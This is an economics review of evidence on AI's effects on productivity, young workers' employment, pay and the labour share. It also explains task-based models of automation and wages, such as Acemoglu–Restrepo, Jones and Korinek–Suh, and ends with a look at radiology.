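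Data on firms can test the J-curve. If it is right, companies that reorganise most heavily around AI should look less productive at first than similar companies that don't, and more productive later. The initial dip is not visible so far. Aldasoro and colleagues estimate that European firms that adopted AI were about 4% more productive, and American finance chiefs report small gains, not losses. Imas does cite work by Kristina McElheran and colleagues as evidence that the cost of integrating AI is masking gains. But if most adopters have no dip, the J-curve cannot explain why their gains are small.

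The formula for measured growth implies that uncounted investment holds down measured growth only while its share of output is rising. Researchers could track that share by asking firms how many paid hours their staff spend on AI training and redesign. Once the share levels off, growth is no longer understated, and the new assets should start to raise measured output. If firms that invested heavily were still no more productive several years later than similar firms that invested less, the uncounted capital would have been worth much less than it cost, and the low productivity figures would have been right.

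## Has AI reduced employment or pay so far?

Economists have found no widespread job losses from AI so far in the United States, Denmark or France. They disagree about young workers, whose employment has weakened in occupations exposed to AI.

### The 19% gap among young workers

The best-known evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American employees. In the August 2026 revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed a fixed set of these firms from January 2021 to June 2026. The sample has 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers in any month. The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure and divided them into five groups.

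Employment across all ages grew about 6% between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and June 2026. In the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew about 4%, which may be a mild slowdown but isn't widespread displacement. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew about 10% in the other three. If it had grown 10% in the exposed occupations too, it would have reached 110% of its starting level instead of 89%:

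$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19$$

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Nearly half of the 19% is growth that didn't happen, so it doesn't mean that 19% of these workers lost their jobs. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and employment of 35- to 49-year-olds in the two most exposed groups grew about 10%.

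A gap like this can overstate how many jobs are missing. Suppose two occupations would each employ 100 young people, but five join the less exposed occupation instead of the more exposed one. The more exposed occupation is now almost 10% behind (95 against 105), although it lost only 5% of its jobs and nobody is out of work. Such switching probably accounts for little of the 19% gap. Employment in less exposed occupations grew between 5% and 16% in every age group, so the 10% growth for young workers doesn't suggest an unusual influx.

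The affected group is also small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in November 2022. Their 21-percentage-point shortfall is therefore at most 0.10 × 0.57 × 0.21 ≈ 1.2% of all jobs in the sample, which is easy to miss in total employment.

The gap comes from hiring, which since 2022 has fallen further for young workers in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Young workers have also been leaving or losing their jobs less often, and that decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations, so departures don't explain the gap.

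Brynjolfsson and colleagues also looked at how people use AI in each occupation, using Anthropic's data on whether Claude users hand over a task or work on it with the model. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations where the share of handed-over tasks was one standard deviation higher. This link was steadily weaker for older workers. Collaborative use had no reliable link with young people's employment and a small positive one with that of workers over 40.

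This is their most direct evidence that AI replaces junior work, because higher interest rates or remote work wouldn't obviously produce the same pattern. But it is still a correlation. The usage data come from 2025 and 2026, well after the gap opened, and the tasks people hand over entirely to AI may be routine work that firms would cut first in any lean period.

Pay has changed much less than employment. Among people who stayed with the same employer, base pay grew slightly more slowly in exposed jobs, but this was true at all ages. Starting pay for young recruits was not clearly linked to exposure. A large fall in demand for young workers would normally lower their pay as well as their numbers, so the pay data are mild evidence against the AI explanation. But employers are often slow to cut pay, and the records leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in the best-paid exposed jobs.

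### Is the gap specific to AI, or to ADP's clients?

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was moving differently from employment in other occupations well before ChatGPT. Between 2018–19 and mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall brought it roughly back to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022, and the other 17 have taken it well below that level. A return to normal after the pandemic can't explain those 17 points, though some of the causes of the earlier decline may have continued.

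Adjusting for education changes the estimates the most. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap between the most and least exposed fifths from 18 points to 9 in one sample, and from 19 points to 6 in a second, where the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero. This adjustment may also remove part of AI's own effect. A weak market for graduates cannot be the whole explanation, because a similar divergence appears in occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree.

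The gap is also much smaller in the American Community Survey, a large household survey by the Census Bureau. The table compares young workers' employment growth between 2022 and 2024 in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. A negative number means growth was lower in the most exposed occupations.

| Gap in percentage points | ADP payrolls | National survey |
|---|---|---|
| All sectors | −13.2 | −2.2 |
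| Professional, information and financial services | −23.1 | −21.3 |
| Education, health and public administration | −7.4 | +24.5 |

The national gap of 2.2 points is too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agree closely on white-collar business services, where AI use is high, and disagree on schools, hospitals and government. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its 2024 survey may explain part of the difference. Without weights, the gap is 4.7 points, still about a third of the ADP figure. ADP's clients are larger than average, and some young people may have moved to smaller firms outside the sample.

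Other government data are closer to the payroll result. Silicon Canals reports that an April 2026 Census Bureau working paper used administrative records to compare combinations of industry and state. In those most exposed to AI, early-career employment was 12% lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mostly because hiring fell. The direction of the ADP finding therefore seems fairly secure, but the 19% may not apply to the whole country.

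Comparing occupations within the same firm removes the effect of a bad year at that firm. Earlier versions of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* emphasised these comparisons, which put the relative decline at 13% and later 16%. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen acknowledge that after improvements to the data, the estimates still show a relative decline but depend more on the choice of method.

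### Did the decline start before ChatGPT?

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) uses monthly unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the chance that a worker in each of 22 broad occupational groups was claiming benefits. This risk is usually much lower in AI-exposed work such as computing than in less exposed work such as construction. This gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT launched. After the launch, risk in the exposed groups levelled off.

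The change also tracked the Federal Reserve's main interest rate. The period after ChatGPT's launch appeared to have a large separate effect, but almost none remained once Frank and colleagues allowed exposed occupations to respond differently to interest rates. However, interest rates rose steeply in the same period that chatbots began to spread, so it is hard for a statistical model to separate their effects.

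Unemployment claims are also a poor measure of what happened to new graduates, because people who have never been hired often can't claim. Frank and colleagues therefore studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They found that even before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier classes. These graduates were also less likely to enter well-paid jobs generally, so the weakness was not specific to exposed work.

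One of their results fits an AI effect better. Graduates who started in more exposed occupations used to earn a premium, after adjustment for education and kind of job, but it has shrunk by about 70% since December 2022. The salaries are estimates from a model built by the data company Revelio Labs, so they are weaker evidence than payroll records.

In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), two economists at Google, attribute most of the early decline to interest rates. They used data on 238 million US job advertisements. Advertisements in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate rises in four decades, and then fell roughly in parallel for junior and senior posts. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance and professional services, which they consider especially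 sensitive to borrowing costs.

A fall in hiring that is similar across age groups can still reduce employment only among the young. Iscenko and Curto Millet imagine an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody and lay nobody off for a year. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the 22–25 group shrinks by a quarter. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them.

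In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (February 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reply that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for instance, is very sensitive to rates but has little exposure to AI. In their August data, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths is about 18 points after adjusting for rate sensitivity. The measure of rate sensitivity predates 2020 and mainly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected software firms and consultancies.

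They partly accept the argument about timing. When they allowed for each firm's overall employment changes, the decline in exposed occupations became significant only in 2024. Other forces therefore probably caused at least some of the fall in 2022 and 2023. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline that started later, because few companies could have reorganised their work around the unreliable chatbots of early 2023.

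Brynjolfsson and colleagues also argue that the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the ageing effect means that a single lasting drop in hiring could produce years of steady decline. If everyone entered an occupation at 22, and hiring fell by a fifth at the end of 2022 and stayed at the lower level, the 22–25 group would shrink by about 5% of its original size each year for four years. It would be about 13% smaller by July 2025 and 18% smaller by June 2026, close to the gaps of 15% and 19% in the payroll data.

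Higher interest rates are a good explanation for why the decline began, but a weaker one for why it has lasted, because relative hiring stayed low after rates came down. The ageing effect should also be weaker in jobs that people start at many different ages, such as those that don't require a degree, yet Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar divergence there.

Other possible explanations are the end of the pandemic hiring boom, a 2022 tax change that raised the cost of employing software developers, and remote work. The gap remains when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, so the hiring boom and the tax change are unlikely to be the main cause. Remote work is harder to rule out. Brynjolfsson and colleagues discuss research by Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler in which allowing for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and junior hiring.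 When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to follow the same method with ADP data, the link remained, so the result seems to depend on the data. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Torsten Slok of Apollo blamed the labour market as a whole, in which firms hire and fire few people.

### Do firms that use AI hire fewer people?

To find out whether the employers that cut hiring were using AI, economists need to know which firms adopted it.

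In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed Danish workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, office clerks and teachers. The latest round, in late 2024, covered 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces. They linked the answers to official monthly records of pay, hours and occupation, and compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

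Two years after the launch, chatbot use had no measurable average effect on earnings or hours, and the estimates rule out effects larger than 2%. The same was true of daily users and of people who reported large productivity gains. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, RFBerlin's summary of the research, reports that 98% of users said chatbots had not affected their earnings. Most said they spent the time saved on other tasks in the same job.

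Early-career employment in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark. The decline was no larger at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, even when the employer also supplied the software and training. This is strong evidence against the simplest AI explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then hire fewer juniors.

The comparison could miss some effects of AI because about 41% of workers used chatbots even where the employer had no AI policy, compared with 93% where it combined encouragement, software and training. If each worker's use of AI reduced junior employment by 4%, junior employment would differ by only about 2% between the two kinds of workplace. The records also stop in December 2024, before coding agents spread and only about a year after Brynjolfsson and colleagues' firm-adjusted estimates begin to show a decline.

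American data on adopters point the other way. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025, updated May 2026) uses LinkedIn career histories for about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its work. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so. They were 3.7% of the firms but had about 16% of the jobs.

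Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms followed parallel trends from 2015 to 2022. From early 2023, junior employment at adopters fell behind, and the gap reached about 9% after six quarters. Senior employment at adopters continued on its earlier trend. The decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring. At adopters, junior employment fell about 7% in exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones.

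Hosseini and Lichtinger tried to rule out other shocks. They compared junior with senior staff inside the same firm in the same quarter, which removes anything that affected the whole firm equally. They also allowed for industry trends that affect juniors and seniors differently, and found no evidence that junior employment at firms that adopted AI had responded unusually strongly to past surprises in interest rates. The remaining weakness is that firms choose whether to adopt AI. A company that has decided to rely on a smaller, more experienced workforce may advertise for an AI specialist as part of the same plan.

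The timing is also puzzling, because junior employment began to fall within months of ChatGPT's release. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms stopped filling posts they expected AI to make unnecessary. They can't test this directly, and Frank and colleagues cite an experiment that counts against it. Employers who saw evidence of what AI could do raised their estimates of how much white-collar work it could automate, but did not change their hiring plans to match. If firms did cut hiring in anticipation and AI then does less than they expected, the lost junior posts could return.

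The Danish and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies define adoption differently. In the Danish data, it means encouraging staff to use a chatbot, which costs little, and 43% of the workers had employers that did so. Adoption in the American data means paying someone to rebuild workflows around AI, a larger commitment that may reduce junior hiring where a chatbot subscription doesn't.

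Even if AI caused the whole decline at the American adopters, those firms employ too few junior workers to explain the national pattern alone. They account for 16% of junior jobs, so a 9% reduction there would remove about 1.4% of the total. A much larger national gap would require similar cuts at many firms that Hosseini and Lichtinger did not count as adopters. That is possible, since employees often use AI without a specialist to introduce it, but the Danish evidence gives little support for it.

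### Evidence from whole labour markets

French data also show a decline in hiring. Since late 2022, permanent hires of young people have fallen more in occupations more exposed to AI, according to *Generative AI*, an article by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

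Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in office occupations, but AI may explain only part of it. The article stresses that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate in French data, as they are in American data. The French finance ministry concluded in June that studies could not yet determine AI's total effect on employment, partly because firms' use of it was still modest (DG Trésor's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026)).

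A fall in youth hiring is not necessarily an effect of AI. In November 2026, Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI (Head Topics, *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*). Norwegian researchers, using data going back to 2015, have not found that AI is displacing young job seekers either, but they see signs that exposed occupations may become harder to enter (Norwegian SciTech News, *AI is not displacing young job seekers yet*, 2026).

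The Budget Lab at Yale University tracks how quickly the mix of occupations changes across the whole American workforce. Its first results, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, showed broad stability in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. By June 2026 the researchers still found no major unemployment from AI, and its effect so far resembled that of the early internet (Kelly, 2026, *One chart shows AI's jobs impact*).

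This method would detect mass displacement but could easily miss a loss of entry-level jobs. If the missing young workers make up about 1% of employment, their absence hardly changes the mix of occupations. The Budget Lab's results are therefore compatible with those from ADP, and Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve accept both. They see some effect on early-career workers and a few narrow occupations, but think most of the transition is still to come.

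### What would separate the explanations?

Most of the studies find that total employment has held up and that young workers are struggling because of weaker hiring rather than widespread layoffs. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research on California's unemployment claims that found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among graduates exposed to AI.

The next year of payroll data should help show why hiring has been weak. If hiring dropped once in 2022 and stayed low, the gap among 22- to 25-year-olds should stop widening around the end of 2026, when everyone employed in that age group will have been hired at the lower rate. If high interest rates caused the drop, hiring in exposed occupations should recover relative to other occupations when interest rates fall. If the gap keeps widening after interest rates fall, AI becomes a more likely cause, especially if hiring fell most for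 work that newer models do well.

Hosseini and Lichtinger found that after 2023, AI-exposed tasks became less common in job advertisements for junior staff at firms that had adopted AI, but not in those for senior staff. Higher interest rates give firms no particular reason to remove these tasks from junior jobs, so the finding is evidence that AI had an effect at those firms, whatever caused the wider slowdown.

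Differences between states are harder to interpret. In the states where people use Claude most, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations has fallen about 19%, and the decline is smallest in the states that use it least. But states that use AI heavily may also have more of the technology companies that overhired during the pandemic.

The most useful evidence would be national records that combine workers' ages and occupations with their employers' actual use of AI. ADP's data cannot provide this because they hide each firm's identity. Economists could use the combined records to check whether junior hiring fell before or after a firm started using AI. They would still miss job cuts at firms that lost business to competitors using AI, since those firms would be recorded as non-adopters.

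### Has AI reduced workers' share of income?

Workers' share of income can fall without job losses if their pay grows more slowly than what they produce. In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. International Business Times reported in December, in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy...*, that 2026 was on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which that share was below half.

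The change in this labour share, $s$, is approximately:

$$\Delta s \approx s \times (g_{\text{pay per hour}} - g_{\text{income per hour}})$$

With a share near 50%, each percentage point by which pay falls behind lowers the share by about half a point.

AI saves 2.17% of work hours, according to the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming. That figure gives a rough upper limit on how much AI could have reduced the labour share by speeding up work. If workers turned all of the saved time into output and employers kept the whole gain, the labour share would be about 1.1 percentage points lower than without AI. The time saved rose by 0.36 points over the previous year, so AI could have lowered the share by about 0.2 points in that year.

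The true effect is probably smaller, because workers don't turn all the time they save into output. Competition may also pass some of the gain to customers. If prices fall in line with costs, hourly income doesn't rise in money terms and the labour share stays the same, although people can buy more with their pay. Danish chatbot users earned no more than similar non-users, but we can't tell from this whether employers or customers benefited.

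The missing entry-level jobs give a similar upper limit on the fall in the labour share. If AI had removed 1.2% of all jobs, all at average pay, without changing output, the labour share would have fallen by about 0.6 percentage points. The real fall is smaller because young workers earn less than average and many will have found other jobs. Time savings may have caused some of these job losses, so adding the two estimates could count part of the effect twice.

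The AI boom can also lower the labour share without displacing anyone. Companies that design chips or rent out computing power earn large revenues with few employees. Suppose an industry that pays workers a quarter of its income increases its share of national income by one percentage point, at the expense of industries that pay workers half. The national labour share falls by 0.25 points even if no worker loses a job or takes a pay cut. A large rise in AI companies' profits could therefore lower the labour share before office automation does.

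Much of the long decline predates generative AI, since the American labour share was already falling in the 2000s. The 49.6% figure also leaves out the earnings of the self-employed, so it can fall when people leave payroll jobs to work for themselves. Industry data would help narrow down the causes of the recent fall. If AI is replacing workers, the share should fall within industries that use it heavily, such as law and finance. If the boom in building AI is responsible, most of the fall should come from the growth of industries that employ few people.

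## When does automating part of the work reduce demand for workers?

Employment and pay records cover only what AI has done so far. To predict what will happen as it takes over more work, economists usually divide production into tasks that either people or machines can do. Automating some of these tasks raises demand for labour in some ways and lowers it in others.

### How automation can lower or raise demand for labour

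Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish three effects of automation on demand for workers. If a mortgage lender buys software to check applicants' documents, the displacement effect is that it needs fewer clerks for each loan. The productivity effect comes from lower costs, which let the lender cut its fees and attract more borrowers. It then needs more people for work the software can't do, such as interviewing applicants. Borrowers also spend what they save on other things that people produce. The reinstatement effect comes from new tasks the lender may create for people, such as investigating documents that fraudsters forged with AI.

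Employment growth had already slowed before generative AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo used industry data to explain why it was slower in the three decades before 2019 than in earlier decades. They found that displacement had sped up, especially in manufacturing, while reinstatement and productivity growth had weakened.

### Why small savings can hurt workers more than large ones

Suppose the lender pays clerks $100,000 a year to check documents, and software to do it costs $95,000. The lender buys the software to save $5,000. The clerks lose $100,000 of work, but only that $5,000 is available for lower fees or other spending. Economists call this "so-so automation". If the software costs $20,000 instead, the clerks lose the same amount of work, but the lender saves $80,000, and much of that will pay for work elsewhere.

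The money spent on software is also income for somebody, including the people who build it. How much of it reaches workers depends largely on how easily the economy can produce more capital. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, derive an approximate formula for the average wage, compared with a world without AI:

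$$\Delta w \approx (\text{share of work done with AI} \times \text{saving on it}) - \tfrac{2}{3} \times \Delta r$$

Here $\Delta r$ is the percentage rise in the price of using capital for a year. Automation needs extra machines, and if they are scarce their owners can charge more, which takes income from workers. The fraction is capital's share of income (40%) divided by labour's (60%).

The table applies their formulas to an economy that fully automates 10% of its work and creates no new tasks. The middle column uses their assumption for the years to 2030, that the supply of capital rises 3% when its price rises 1%.

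| Cost saving on automated work | Wage change, capital slow to adjust | Wage change, capital fully adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −4% | +0.5% |
| 40% | +1% | +5% |
| 60% | +5% | +9% |

While capital is slow to adjust, automation must cut costs by about a third for the average wage to rise. Once there are enough machines for their price to return to normal, the average wage rises in every case. If AI instead helps workers do the same tasks faster, without taking over any of them, the formulas give a higher average wage even when capital is scarce.

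An average can hide large losses for some workers. In Korinek and colleagues' most extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Wages in cognitive occupations are then 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other occupations are 34% higher, partly because Korinek and colleagues assume no rapid progress in robotics.

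### Will customers buy enough more?

For a single occupation, the size of the productivity effect depends heavily on the price elasticity of demand, $e$, which is the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. Suppose output per hour doubles and the price halves. Sales rise by a factor of $2^e$, and each unit takes half as much labour, so hours worked change by a factor of

$$\frac{2^e}{2} = 2^{\,e-1}$$

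With an elasticity of 0.5, hours fall by 29%. At 1 they stay the same, and at 1.5 they rise by 41%.

The price halves only if labour is the whole cost and competition passes the entire saving on to customers. If wages are half of a firm's costs, doubling output per hour lowers total costs by only a quarter. The results are then much worse for workers:

| Price elasticity | Hours if price halves | Hours if price falls by a quarter |
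|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −29% | −42% |
| 1 | 0% | −33% |
| 1.5 | +41% | −23% |

If the price falls by only a quarter, the elasticity has to be about 2.4 to keep hours unchanged. A firm that keeps its prices high and takes the saving as profit affects its industry's employment in the same way as a firm with high equipment and rent costs.

Evidence from early adopters can be too optimistic about employment across an industry. A translation agency that uses AI software to cut its prices before its rivals do will win customers from them and may hire more staff. Once every agency has the same software, the total hours of work across the industry depend on how much more translation customers buy at the lower prices.

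Food is the classic case of low elasticity, because people can eat only so much more when it gets cheaper. AI Frontiers' *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* points out that farm machinery replaced the vast majority of jobs in the economy, yet workers as a whole continued to thrive. Households spent less of their income on food and more on other things, and workers moved into the industries that supplied them. An elasticity below 1 therefore means fewer jobs in an occupation, but not necessarily fewer in total.

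### When the remaining human tasks become more valuable

Demand also depends on how well one task can replace another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, the percentage by which buyers shift from one task to another when their relative price changes by 1%. If $\sigma$ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and as one gets cheaper, buyers spend a smaller share of their money on it and a larger share on the tasks that are still expensive.

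The economist Charles Jones calls the expensive tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link. The standard example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because rubber seals failed in the cold. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times as productive. The computer can invert a matrix (a standard operation on a table of numbers) almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

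Suppose AI supplies unlimited amounts of tasks that make up a share $s$ of the economy's costs, and the amount of all other work stays the same. If tasks are complements, output rises by a factor of

$$(1-s)^{-\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

Software is about 2% of GDP, so with $\sigma = 0.5$ unlimited free software would raise GDP by only about 2%, the figure Jones gives. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (Conversable Economist, 2026), a blog post summarising a later version of his essay, also reports a calculation in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which is half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by just 19%.

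That result depends on very strong complementarity. The formula gives 19% when $\sigma$ is 0.2, but 35% at 0.3 and 100% at 0.5. The formula also leaves out any extra output from displaced workers. If they all moved into the remaining work and did it as well as the people already there, GDP would more than double even with $\sigma$ at 0.2.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, choose a value of 0.3, partly because studies of how easily firms replace labour with capital nearly always find values below 1. They also cite the fall in computers' share of business income from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0% recently, even as computing power grew enormously. We would expect such a fall if computers complement the rest of the economy. But those computers needed people to operate them, so they may be a poor guide to AI agents that can finish a job alone.

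Wages and the labour share can also move in opposite directions. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) models AI as a substitute for labour as a whole. More AI lowers the labour share if the elasticity of substitution between AI and labour is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above about 3. Between those values, wages rise, but more slowly than output.

Complementarity can raise pay within a job too. Suppose a job has four tasks of equal length, and AI takes over three of them at almost no cost. A worker can complete the job four times as often, so an hour of the remaining task may be worth up to four times as much. If AI then takes over the fourth task, nobody will pay a person more for the job than the machine costs. Jones uses radiologists as an example of partial automation and Uber drivers as an example of full automation.

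An occupation can lose jobs even as pay per worker rises. If output per hour quadruples, the price falls to a quarter and the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, customers buy twice as much, so the occupation needs only half as many hours. Pay also depends on which tasks are left. Korinek and colleagues cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson in which automating the less expert parts of a job raises the wage, while automating the expert parts lowers it. In the second case, more people can do the remaining work, so there is more competition for it.

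In software development, the weak links today are reviewing code and deciding what to build, which is why Demirer and colleagues found a much smaller rise in finished releases than in lines of code. This work keeps developers in demand only as long as AI can't do it well and companies don't find a way to manage without it.

Jones also expects weak links to delay large changes rather than prevent them. In simulations by Jones and Tonetti, annual growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075 if automation continues as it has since 1950, but growth becomes explosive around 2060 if the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has. Other economists expect less delay. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough.

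### Can AI do the new tasks as well?

New work has often replaced old work. According to a Carnegie Endowment report on AI and labour, 60% of American jobs in 2018 were in professions that did not exist in 1940. At a constant rate over those 78 years, that means new jobs replaced about 1.2% of the remaining older ones each year.

AI could outpace that. In the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, AI fully automates about 2%, 9% or 27% of all work between 2024 and 2030. The highest figure works out to 4% to 5% a year. The comparison is rough because professions and tasks are different units, but new work would have to appear much faster than it used to in order to keep up. In the mildest scenario, people gain one new task for every two they lose, which is the ratio Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated from past data. In the extreme scenario, they gain none.

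In the simulations in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), workers' share of income eventually settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks fully offset automation.

Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that people have a comparative advantage in new tasks when they first appear. This was reasonable for single-purpose machines, because a new task needed a new machine. It is less obviously true of AI models that can attempt almost any task someone describes. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs only recombine basic mental tasks that already existed. Writing instructions for a chatbot, for example, involves deciding what you want, describing it, reading the answer and judging whether to try again. If AI can already do each of those, it can do the new job from the start.

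Someone has to turn a vague need into a task that AI can complete. Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, calls the expense of specifying the job, supplying data and verifying the result a "packaging cost". If this cost is lower than the value of the result, firms keep creating tasks and computing capacity stays scarce. People's time then keeps its value, because their work saves computing capacity. In Garicano's model, less skilled workers become redundant only if AI can work without a person, computing capacity exceeds the work available for it, and packaging new work costs too much.

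### The race between automation and capital

Korinek and Suh combine displacement, complementarity and investment in one model. They rank tasks by complexity, which they interpret as how much computing it takes for a machine to do them. People can do all tasks, while machines can do only those below a certain level of complexity, which rises over time. The tasks are complements.

Let $\Phi$ be the share of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, in units that do equal work on an automated task. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

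$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

With ten units of capital for each unit of labour, this holds until machines can do 10/11 of tasks, or about 91%. Beyond that point, the tasks that only humans can do cannot usefully occupy everyone, so some people have to work on tasks that machines also do. There they earn no more than it would cost to use a machine instead. Because workers can move between tasks, everyone's wage falls to that level.

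The table shows the model's results for this amount of capital when tasks are strong complements ($\sigma = 0.2$). Output and wages are both 1 when there is no automation.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 70% | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 |
| 85% | 9.5 | 6.0 |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 |

At first wages rise with output, because plentiful machines make each hour of human work more valuable. Wages peak when machines can do about 83% of tasks and then fall by 85%, even though people are still needed for some tasks. The point at which labour stops being scarce does not depend on $\sigma$, so weak links raise wages for a long time but don't prevent the later fall.

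Investment can prevent automation from reducing demand for workers, at least while machines can't do some tasks. More capital per worker raises the share of tasks that machines can take over before labour stops being scarce. Korinek and Suh therefore describe a race between automation and capital accumulation. In one case they consider, there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and the share that machines can't do shrinks by a constant percentage each year. With the values in their simulations, wages grow 2% a year if this share shrinks by 1% a year. They grow fastest, at 18% a year, if it shrinks by 9% a year. Faster automation slows wage growth, and wages collapse if the share shrinks by more than 18% a year.

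These thresholds are high because the model economy can eventually expand its capital by 18% a year, whereas American businesses increased their capital input by 2.7% in 2025. Higher returns would encourage more investment. But if capital could never grow faster than 6% a year, wages would collapse once the share of human-only tasks shrank by more than 6% a year.

Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios, which differ mainly in their assumptions about the hardest tasks:

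| Scenario | Tasks that machines can't do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year but never run out | Rise about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink quickly, but a group of hard tasks remains | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

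What happens to wages depends on whether we assume that human tasks have a maximum complexity. If they do, machines eventually become able to do all of them and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. If there is no maximum, wages can rise forever, provided enough hard tasks remain and capital grows fast enough.

The complexity of purely mental work seems likely to have a limit, because a human brain can do only a finite amount of computation. But people can keep doing some work for reasons unrelated to complexity. Korinek and Suh mention priests, judges and lawmakers, whom society may not want to replace even if machines could do their jobs. If there are enough such jobs, they can keep labour scarce and wages growing.

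The simulations treat all workers as identical. When Korinek and Suh allow for different skills, wages keep rising for a shrinking group whose skills are hard to automate, while automation devalues the work of most others. The average wage could then rise for years after most people's pay had started to fall.

### Radiology as a test

The number of American radiologists has risen by 17% since 2016, and their average pay has gone from about $350,000 to $570,000, according to *Three Ways to Think About AI and Jobs*. Vacancy rates are close to record highs. This growth came after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, and even though some AI models were outperforming them on benchmarks within about a year. Faster, Please!'s *AI and the radiologist apocalypse that wasn't* reports that the number of radiologists rose by 55% at the Mayo Clinic,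 a large hospital group that uses AI widely.

Radiologists' pay rose by 63% over the decade while consumer prices rose by roughly a third, so their real pay rose by about a fifth. Because the number of radiologists rose too, demand for them must have grown faster than supply. If AI reduced that demand, other factors more than offset the reduction. The figures don't show that AI raised demand, because an ageing population needs more scans anyway.

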